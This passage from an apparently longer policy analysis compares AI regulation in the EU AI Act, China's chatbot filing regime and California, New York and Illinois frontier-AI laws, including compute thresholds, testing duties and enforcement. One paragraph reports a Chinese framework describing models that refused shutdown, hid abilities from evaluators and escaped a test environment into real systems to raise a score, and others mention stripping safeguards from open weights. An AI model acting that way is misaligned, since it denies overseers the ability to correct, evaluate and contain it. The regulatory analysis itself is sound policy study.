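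The early start on autonomous weapons therefore achieved very little. Researchers and diplomats foresaw the problem, but several governments wanted the weapons and could keep the talks from imposing binding rules on them. Twelve years of discussion also gave armies time to find out how useful the weapons were. If the experts finish in 2028 and governments then ratify a protocol as quickly as they did for lasers, it will take effect in about 2031, seventeen years after the first meeting.

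## The European Union's AI Act

Unlike the diplomats in Geneva, the European Union can pass laws about its internal market even if a few member governments object. In June 2024 it adopted the AI Act, the first broad law on AI in any major economy. The Act does not cover systems built purely for military use.

The Act is a form of product safety law. A European toy manufacturer has to check each design against a list of legal requirements, keep records of the checks, and put a CE mark on the toy to declare that it complies. Inspectors can order the toy off the market if the declaration is false. The AI Act extends this approach to software and sorts AI systems by what people use them for. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) gives spam filters as an example of a system that faces no requirements. The makers of chatbots must tell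 users that they are dealing with AI. Systems for "high-risk" uses need a conformity assessment (a documented check that the system meets the requirements) before sale, and a few uses are illegal. Sorting by use doesn't work for general-purpose models, so they have separate rules.

### A banned use

The Act bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminate scraping, however thoroughly they are tested and documented. The ban covers, for example, a system that copies millions of photographs from social media into a face database so that a company can sell police forces a tool for identifying people in pictures.

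That ban has applied since February 2, 2025, but it came late, because the American company Clearview AI was selling this kind of service before the European Commission proposed the Act. The ban on social scoring, which means rating people's general behaviour and treating them worse for it, came before such systems were common in Europe. This second ban is weak evidence that the EU can act early, since few European companies or governments planned to build a social scoring system.

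### Taking a hiring tool to market

Software that ranks job applicants from their CVs is a typical high-risk system. From December 2027, companies will have to follow a series of steps to sell a new one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full text.

1. **Classification.** The company checks the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format might be exempt, but one that ranks people is not.
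2. **Risk management.** The company works out how the tool could harm applicants, tests for those harms and reduces them. The tool might have learned to mark people down for gaps in employment, for example, which would hurt many mothers.
3. **Data.** The company examines its training data for bias. It may use sensitive information such as ethnicity if it can't detect the bias any other way, but must delete the information once it has corrected the bias.
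4. **Documentation.** The company writes a technical file for inspectors and instructions for employers. It also designs the tool to keep logs and to let a person overrule it.
5. **Conformity assessment.** The company checks its own work against the requirements and signs a declaration that the tool complies.
6. **Registration.** The company attaches the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database.
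7. **Monitoring.** After the sale, the company tracks how the tool performs and reports serious incidents. A substantial change to the tool requires a new assessment.

These rules apply before a tool goes on sale, but they are much weaker than drug approval because no official examines the tool first. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, companies assess themselves for every listed high-risk use except biometrics, such as face recognition. Even a face-recognition company can avoid an outside assessor if it has fully applied the official technical standards.

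Self-assessment gives companies little reason to look hard for faults in their own products, the same problem Peltzman described in the drug industry before 1962. The technical file should still help after something goes wrong, since an inspector can see what the company tested and what it ignored. The Commission can also extend mandatory outside assessment to more uses later without a new law.

The danger was already known when lawmakers wrote the rule on hiring software. Companies had sold such software for years, and by 2018 Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that marked down women's CVs. Like American car safety law, the rule came after this kind of product was already in use, but it applies to each new product before it is sold.

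### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (each one a single addition or multiplication) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model, usually its developer, must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

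The Act imposes much stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", those whose advanced capabilities could harm public health, security or society on a large scale. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, a standard type in 2024, would take about five weeks to perform them.

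The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a company can calculate how much computation a model will use before training starts, because it knows how many chips it has booked and for how long. It can't test the model for dangerous abilities until the model exists. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before the model is finished. A count of operations also leaves little room for argument, like the count of days in British embryo law.

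The threshold creates only a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is less capable than presumed, and is exempt from the extra duties once the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the model's number of parameters and the quality of its data. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces these criteria.

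Computing power is a crude measure of danger, and it gets cruder as more efficient training allows dangerous models to fall below the Act's threshold. As chips get cheaper, more companies can also train fairly ordinary models above it. In 2024, only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). California set its threshold ten times higher than the EU's.

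Lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated, so they called it "initial" and told the Commission to change it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months (or six, if they ask for more time), which is far quicker than passing a new law. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

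Modified models are another weak point. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This spares thousands of small firms, but removing the safeguards from a published model takes far less computing power than that.

### What providers must do before release

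The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the Act's duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article doesn't say that any of this has to happen before release. The Act's preamble says testing should take place particularly before a model first goes on the market, but a preamble only guides how courts interpret the duties.

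The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out the detailed timing. Independent experts led the drafting. The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Companies don't have to sign the code, but one that doesn't must show the Commission that it meets the same legal duties in another way.

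A company that has signed the code of practice must write a safety framework before it releases a model. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it must also report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The code also calls for independent outside testers, who should get access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip outside testing if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find qualified testers after reasonable efforts. Companies could end up using the second exception often, since few organisations have the skills to do the testing.

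Companies that follow the code do most of the safety work before release, but they don't need permission to release a model. Even the American drug law of 1938 gave officials 60 days to object before a drug went on sale. The AI Office receives the report, but companies don't have to wait for its response before releasing the model. If the office finds the report alarming, it has to act against a model that people may already be using.

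The AI Act only partly covers internal deployment. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market are outside the Act. But the Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model only to design the next one could argue that neither condition applied. Yet some of the worst risks, including loss of control, could arise in that situation.

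### Which parts were early

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), an essay by Tekla Emborg on Verfassungsblog, points out that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI and dealt only with systems designed for specific purposes. The omission was partly an oversight, because OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, since 2020.

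National governments noticed the Act's gap on general-purpose AI systems before the public did. They adopted their negotiating position on December 6, 2022, according to European Sources Online, six days after ChatGPT came out. It already had a short section on these systems but left the duties to a later decision. ChatGPT made the subject urgent. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and the rules for the most powerful models became one of the hardest parts of the final talks. Technology companies lobbied to keep such models out of the Act, and France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to regulate themselves. Negotiators agreed on the present rules on December 9, 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

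Currie and colleagues use the Act as an example of reactive regulation and write that generative AI spurred it. The Act was proposed too early for that to be true of the whole law, but the description is fair for the rules on general-purpose models, which mostly took shape after millions of people had started using one.

Those rules began to apply in August 2025, which puts them at position 3 in the ordering above, after deployment but before the serious harm they address. No AI model had yet helped to cause a biological attack or escaped human control, so lawmakers were acting on a forecast. This counts against the claim that institutions respond only to visible harm. The rules are also in place before each new frontier model is deployed, and the lawmakers who wrote them had less past harm to learn from than those who wrote the drug laws.

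### The delay of 2026

The Act came into force on August 1, 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules for hiring tools would have begun to apply.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
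| First bans, including face scraping | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
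| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The official explanation for the delay is mostly practical. The Act requires a hiring tool to be suitably accurate, for instance, but leaves the method of measuring accuracy to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The organisations writing the standards were late, and so were the countries setting up authorities to enforce the rules. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would greatly raise costs without a good enough reason.

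The European Commission also wanted to make the EU more competitive, and it presented its proposal as part of a programme to do that and lighten the burden on business. Several of the changes have little to do with late standards. Lawmakers moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements and into the separate law on machinery safety, gave mid-sized companies some of the concessions that small ones already had, and weakened a duty to train staff in using AI.

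Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes an earlier version of the plan, in which the length of the delay depended on when the standards were ready. The final law has fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. But if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

The delay also lets more products avoid the rules, because a high-risk system already on sale when they begin to apply is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to release products just before the deadline, even though an ex ante rule should ensure that products are assessed before release.

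The new ban on sexual images was a response to harm. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images, and possibly images of child abuse, from its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. The Commission had to use a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban covers apps made to produce such images, as well as more general systems whose makers could have foreseen the problem and didn't take adequate precautions. It applies from December 2, 2026, less than a year after the investigation opened. This puts the ban at position 4, after serious harm, but it is fast compared with Ogburn's half-century lag.

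### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

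The 2026 amendments extended the AI Office's supervision beyond models to many AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model and those inside the largest online platforms. The Office can also inspect companies' premises and impose daily penalties on companies that don't cooperate.

In the year before it gained its enforcement powers, the AI Office received information from providers and discussed how they assess and reduce risks, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code, though Meta publicly refused in 2025. The Commission prefers to keep starting with dialogue and use its formal powers only where that isn't enough, so "in one important way, nothing changes in August". This may work well with companies that want to cooperate, but outsiders can't judge what private conversations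 have achieved.

The AI Office may also be too small. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 amendments call for the Commission to provide enough staff but don't set a number.

### Was the Act premature?

By one assessment, the EU regulated AI before understanding it, then had to amend the law before adoption and delay it afterwards. Neuillé (2025) warns in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* that early AI laws risk quickly becoming irrelevant. Even the definition of AI was unstable. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, revised its own in November 2023, a month before the final deal on the Act.

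Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, objects to the Act's basic design, which assumes that lawmakers can list the risks in advance. Companies redesign their products to avoid such a list, and users can get around it unintentionally. For example, an employer might paste fifty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best five. The Act could treat that employer as the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties described above, but few employers would realise this and inspectors would rarely find out.

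The other assessment is that the unfinished Act let the EU respond quickly to ChatGPT. Lawmakers already had a bill, negotiating teams and a plan for enforcement, and added the rules for general-purpose models in about a year. The Act took more than three years from proposal to signature. If the Commission had started from nothing in early 2023 and the process had taken as long, the law would have been signed in about spring 2026 at the earliest, and companies would have needed more time before it applied. The EU has moved faster, passing the 2026 amendments in under eight months, but those changed an existing law and gave many companies a delay they wanted.

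The quick addition was also substantive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

The second assessment is more convincing for general-purpose models, and the criticism of the high-risk rules needs some adjustment. The high-risk rules ran late because the EU hadn't finished the standards or set up the national authorities, and hiring software had hardly moved beyond what the law covered. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models last, but these took effect earlier. They apply to a small number of companies with one central supervisor, and experts wrote the code of practice in about nine months. The high-risk rules cover many industries and depend on authorities in 27 countries. As the experts whom Ojanen and colleagues questioned in 2024 had expected, an early law is of little use if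 nobody prepares to carry it out.

Paz's objection remains strong for uses nobody has thought of. The Commission's power to update the threshold and designate models partly addresses it, but only if the Commission uses that power.

### Slowing the technology down

Emborg argues that governments could address the pacing problem by slowing down the development or deployment of the technology, whereas most discussions assume that the law has to speed up. She thinks Europeans were wrong to dismiss slowing down, and partly blames companies for encouraging the idea that it was impossible or bad strategy. She wanted policymakers to work out how an "emergency brake" on highly capable AI might operate in case they ever needed one.

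The Act slows deployment slightly by requiring work before release, and the power to withdraw a model could be used to restrict its sale in the EU. The Act has no mechanism for pausing a model's training on the grounds that society isn't ready for it.

In 2026, with the standards late, the EU could have slowed deployment modestly by keeping new hiring tools off the market until companies had a way to show the tools were safe. Under European crop law, official delays had kept seed companies' products off the market for years. With AI, lawmakers instead postponed the duties and allowed the products onto the market. That was probably sensible for software already in wide use, because a sudden halt would have disrupted thousands of employers. But it would be a dangerous precedent for frontier models, because safety testing could easily fall behind their abilities.

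The EU would find it hard to slow or stop frontier AI development alone, because companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable models. It can threaten to close a large market to them, which gives it some influence over how they test a model before selling it there. It has much less influence over a company willing to release a model elsewhere first or keep it for internal use.

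## China's registration of AI services before public release

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public first submits it to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. Officials call this procedure filing, but in practice it works much like licensing, because companies generally wait for the CAC to accept the filing before they release the chatbot. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company can release a chatbot without official approval.

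### Three sets of rules in eighteen months

China has no general AI law. Regulators have written separate rules for particular kinds of service, and the first, for algorithms that recommend videos, news and products, took effect in March 2022. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), companies must let people turn off personalised recommendations and may not use someone's shopping habits to charge them an unreasonably different price. Services that could influence public opinion must also assess their security and file their algorithms with regulators. These rules came after recommendation algorithms had already been in use for years.

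The second set of rules covers synthetic media, meaning text, speech, images or virtual people that software generates. Regulators adopted it in November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it took effect in January 2023. One rule requires companies to verify users' real identities before letting them post, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of faked videos, but they included text generation, so the rules already covered chatbots when Chinese companies began building rivals to ChatGPT.

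The CAC published a draft of the third set, on generative AI, in April 2023. In July, it and six other government bodies issued the final "interim measures", which took effect on August 15. Baidu had demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March but offered it only to invited users. It opened Ernie Bot to everyone on August 31, and several competitors opened theirs at about the same time.

For Chinese chatbots, the interim measures therefore belong at position 2, after the capability but before deployment. The companies they applied to waited to release their chatbots, even though they were racing to catch up with OpenAI. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that institutions cannot act before a technology is in use.

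The registration requirement is weaker evidence that institutions can foresee new dangers. ChatGPT was already in use abroad, and the CAC had been policing online speech for years. The CAC had to predict very little because it objected to certain statements whether a person or an AI made them, much as opponents of embryo research objected to the research itself.

### How a company files a chatbot

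The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) contains the technical requirements. This national standard took effect in November 2025 and built on a technical document from February 2024. It is formally a recommendation, but it was written to support the filing system.

1. **Deciding whether to file.** The duty covers public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning those that could influence what many people think or do. A general chatbot easily qualifies. The company needs two filings, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*: one for the algorithm, with the central CAC, and one for the generative AI service, with the CAC's provincial office.
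2. **Checking the training data.** The company samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, staff inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
3. **Testing the answers.** The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and updates them at least once a month. Staff put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
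4. **Testing the refusals.** The company also writes 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer, and staff try at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second.
5. **Official review.** The provincial office reviews the application, and the national CAC makes the final decision. Officials can also question the chatbot themselves.
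6. **Publication.** The CAC adds the service to a public list. The company must display the model's name and filing number where users can see them.
7. **Monitoring.** The company watches for prohibited requests and suspends users who persist. After an important update to the model, it repeats its own safety assessment.

A chatbot could not pass the test by refusing to discuss China at all. It would do well on the questions that a model should refuse, but it would fail on those that a model should answer, which include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

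A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model has an easier route. It registers with the local office and does not go through the national procedure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

### More than a thousand services

By October 31, 2026, companies had completed 1,245 national filings and 955 local registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals in the table come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

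| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026 the CAC accepted 133 services, an average of more than two a day. Three of them run on the phone itself, and one imitates a human companion. China had introduced special rules for that type of service in July.

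The industry grew quickly under this system. Cao (2026), in *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*, reports that 602 million people in China were using generative AI by December 2025, nearly two and a half times as many as a year earlier. The filing requirement may have slowed that growth but didn't stop it. A government can therefore require something close to approval for AI services on a large scale, which critics of an "FDA for AI" often doubt.

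But the CAC accepted 446 AI services in 2025, nearly ten times the number of new drugs the FDA approved, so the CAC's reviews must be far shallower than the FDA's.

The CAC also relies heavily on enforcement after release. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of services and applications on the official lists. The campaign may have counted products differently from the lists, but many AI products evidently reach the public without effective screening.

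### Delay and cost

The CAC announces how many services complete the procedure, but not how many companies apply, how many fail or how long they wait, so outsiders can't calculate the average delay. Baidu demonstrated Ernie Bot five and a half months before opening it to the public. The filing rules can't have caused all of that delay, because they didn't exist for most of the period and Baidu was still improving the product.

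The tests look cheap. If an employee needs five minutes to judge each answer, the minimum of 1,600 questions takes about 133 hours, or a little over three weeks of full-time work. Checking the training data and preparing the documents would add to this, but a company that can afford to train a large model can afford the tests. The cost would be a greater burden for a small start-up, which is a good reason to offer applications an easier route.

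Other parts of the standard would be very expensive to follow if officials enforced them literally. For example, a company must get consent or have another legal basis before training on anyone's personal information, and this is hardly feasible for text copied from millions of websites. CSET writes in a note to its translation of the standard that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in Chinese AI.

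### What the tests look for

The standard divides its 31 risks into five groups. The first is content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the government, support for separatism, harm to the national image, pornography and harmful falsehoods. The second is discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age. The other three are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as defamation, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

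Political content gets the most attention. Companies must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other risks have no set minimum. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules. Many of the other risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, would be familiar to a European regulator.

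Nearly all of these tests concern what a chatbot says rather than what it could help someone do. None of the 31 risks is specifically about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. An examiner could perhaps treat instructions for making a pathogen as a danger to national security, but the standard doesn't require any questions on the subject.

The pass marks would also be far too low for such dangers. A model can answer one in twenty of the questions it should refuse and still pass. This may be tolerable for forbidden political opinions, especially since keyword filters can catch some of those answers before users see them. But a model that gave useful instructions to one in twenty people who asked how to make a biological weapon would be extremely dangerous, and anyone it refused could ask again.

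### Catastrophic risks enter the guidance

Chinese officials have started to pay more attention to these dangers, mostly in non-binding documents. TC260, the committee that writes China's AI security standards, published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer report that the committee warned of terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to leave sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To address loss of control, it suggested "circuit breakers" that people could use in an emergency.

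TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, describing models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to get a better score. It also discusses AI agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own initiative. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* highlights the committee's warning of a "self-accelerating trend" of AI improving itself.

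That September an official at the CAC's technical centre said that regular professional testing was still urgently needed to detect contaminated training data and hidden flaws in open-source components, and to check the strength of safeguards (CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

Guidance can become binding fairly quickly in China. Four months after the first framework appeared in September 2024, TC260 had drafted a list of standards to implement it, and within another nine months some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety, and that a state-backed institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. The filing tests could therefore cover catastrophic risks within a few years. But the government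 may not consider this urgent. The newsletter also describes a report in which CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

### Research, internal use and open weights

The interim measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption protects research, but it also applies to internal deployment, so a company could use a powerful unreleased model to write code or design its successor without filing anything. The EU's AI Act has a narrower gap because it covers at least some internal uses.

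Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface. A developer who only posts weights for download offers neither kind of interface and so appears to fall outside the filing duty. Anyone who uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China must file.

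The Cyberspace Administration of China may spend weeks examining a chatbot while people around the world download the model behind it. They can run the model without the developer's keyword filters and train it to stop refusing requests. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models for download.

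TC260 acknowledges in its latest framework that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can update every copy. In the previous version, it did little more than call for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. China introduced new export controls on AI in autumn 2026, but they did not end open-weight release, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

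### Whether filing has made models safer

Filing has probably made Chinese chatbots less likely to produce the content the government prohibits, since companies have to test for it. There is little sign that it has reduced the risk of catastrophe. CAICT tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT's tests have identified high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the published results are anonymous. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that in one evaluation, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

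This doesn't mean that filing made the models more dangerous, and they might have been worse without it. But the American developers got better refusals from their models without any comparable legal requirement, so a company's own priorities seem to matter more here than whether it must file. Companies tend to meet the standards a regulator tests for, and the CAC has mostly tested for other things.

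### Could another country copy it?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can write rules with other ministries, judge whether a company has met them and order a service offline without a new vote in a legislature. Companies seldom challenge it in court. This helps explain how the CAC went from a draft to binding rules in about four months, while the EU needed about a year just to agree on its rules for general-purpose models. It also means that a company whose chatbot is rejected is unlikely to learn whether the CAC really objected to its safety or its political content.

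An American agency would need authority from Congress to require similar registration, and courts would almost certainly strike down the political tests. Courts might accept other tests, such as whether a model helps people make pathogens, but the CAC has barely tried these, so China's experience offers little evidence about them.

Other countries could more easily copy some of the administrative design. Testing whether a model refuses too few or too many requests would be useful anywhere. The separate route for applications built on a model that officials have already examined would also be useful, because it lets a small national staff concentrate on the models.

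## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, states regulated frontier models before Congress did. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California, New York and Illinois have since passed milder laws, which mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

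### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety plan and "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" (quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). The developer would also have had to protect the model from theft.

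Before releasing the finished model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

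The bill was weaker than drug approval, because the company would have judged for itself whether the risk was reasonable. But it covered training and internal deployment, which European and Chinese rules mostly don't regulate.

Supporters of the bill, including Geoffrey Hinton, argued that a company spending $100 million on a model could afford to test it, and that the leading developers had already promised to do so. OpenAI opposed the bill, as Gluck reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought governments should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and whose maker can't control which. The analogy is imperfect because an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests.

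According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also feared that the computing threshold would become outdated, as the EU's might. Pho (2026) recounts in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight Californian members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in a state bill. They complained that it dealt with hypothetical extreme risks and neglected harms AI was already causing.

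Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The Hill quotes his warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't account for whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do.

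Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked the dangers of small models can't have been decisive, because the law he signed a year later has the same computing threshold. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, but regulating by setting, like approving each deployment separately, doesn't suit models that can help design weapons.

### Three laws built on disclosure

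After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" policy, in which companies manage their own risks but have to show outsiders how they do it. Wiener then rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow this approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, and the final version drops the bar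 on release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the amended law requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's.

Two legislatures had therefore voted, based on a forecast, to prohibit the release of dangerous models, but in both states the governor kept the prohibition from becoming law. This is evidence that legislatures can act early, though it also shows how easily one official can undo the attempt.

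Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, which follows the same template and adds a yearly audit. Dunne (2026) thinks the three states coordinated on purpose. The dates and penalties below come mainly from two law firms' summaries, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
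|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

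All three laws cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with billions in investment but no revenue would be exempt from most of the duties, however capable its model.

### Duties before and after release

Suppose a large developer trains a new frontier model in spring 2028, starts using it internally in June and releases it to the public in September.

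1. **Before and during training.** The company must already have published a safety framework, which explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what level of risk it considers too high and how it protects its models from theft. It writes the framework itself. It needs no permission to train the model and doesn't have to tell anyone that it is doing so.
2. **Internal use, from June.** The framework must also cover the risks of using models inside the company. In California the company sends the state a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The summaries are confidential.
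3. **Release, in September.** The company must publish a transparency report on the model, giving its intended uses, the restrictions on it, the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside testers. In California it may publish the report at the moment of release.
4. **After release.** The company reports serious incidents by the deadlines in the table. California and New York shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In Illinois an outside auditor checks each year whether the company has complied.

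Release triggers only one of these duties, the transparency report, and most leading developers already published a similar document, called a system card. Officials don't have to approve the report or even read it. None of the three laws sets a level of danger above which a developer can't release a model.

The laws constrain companies mainly by requiring them to follow their own frameworks and forbidding them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The state can fine a company for skipping a test if it promised to check whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, but a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only "appropriate" testing.

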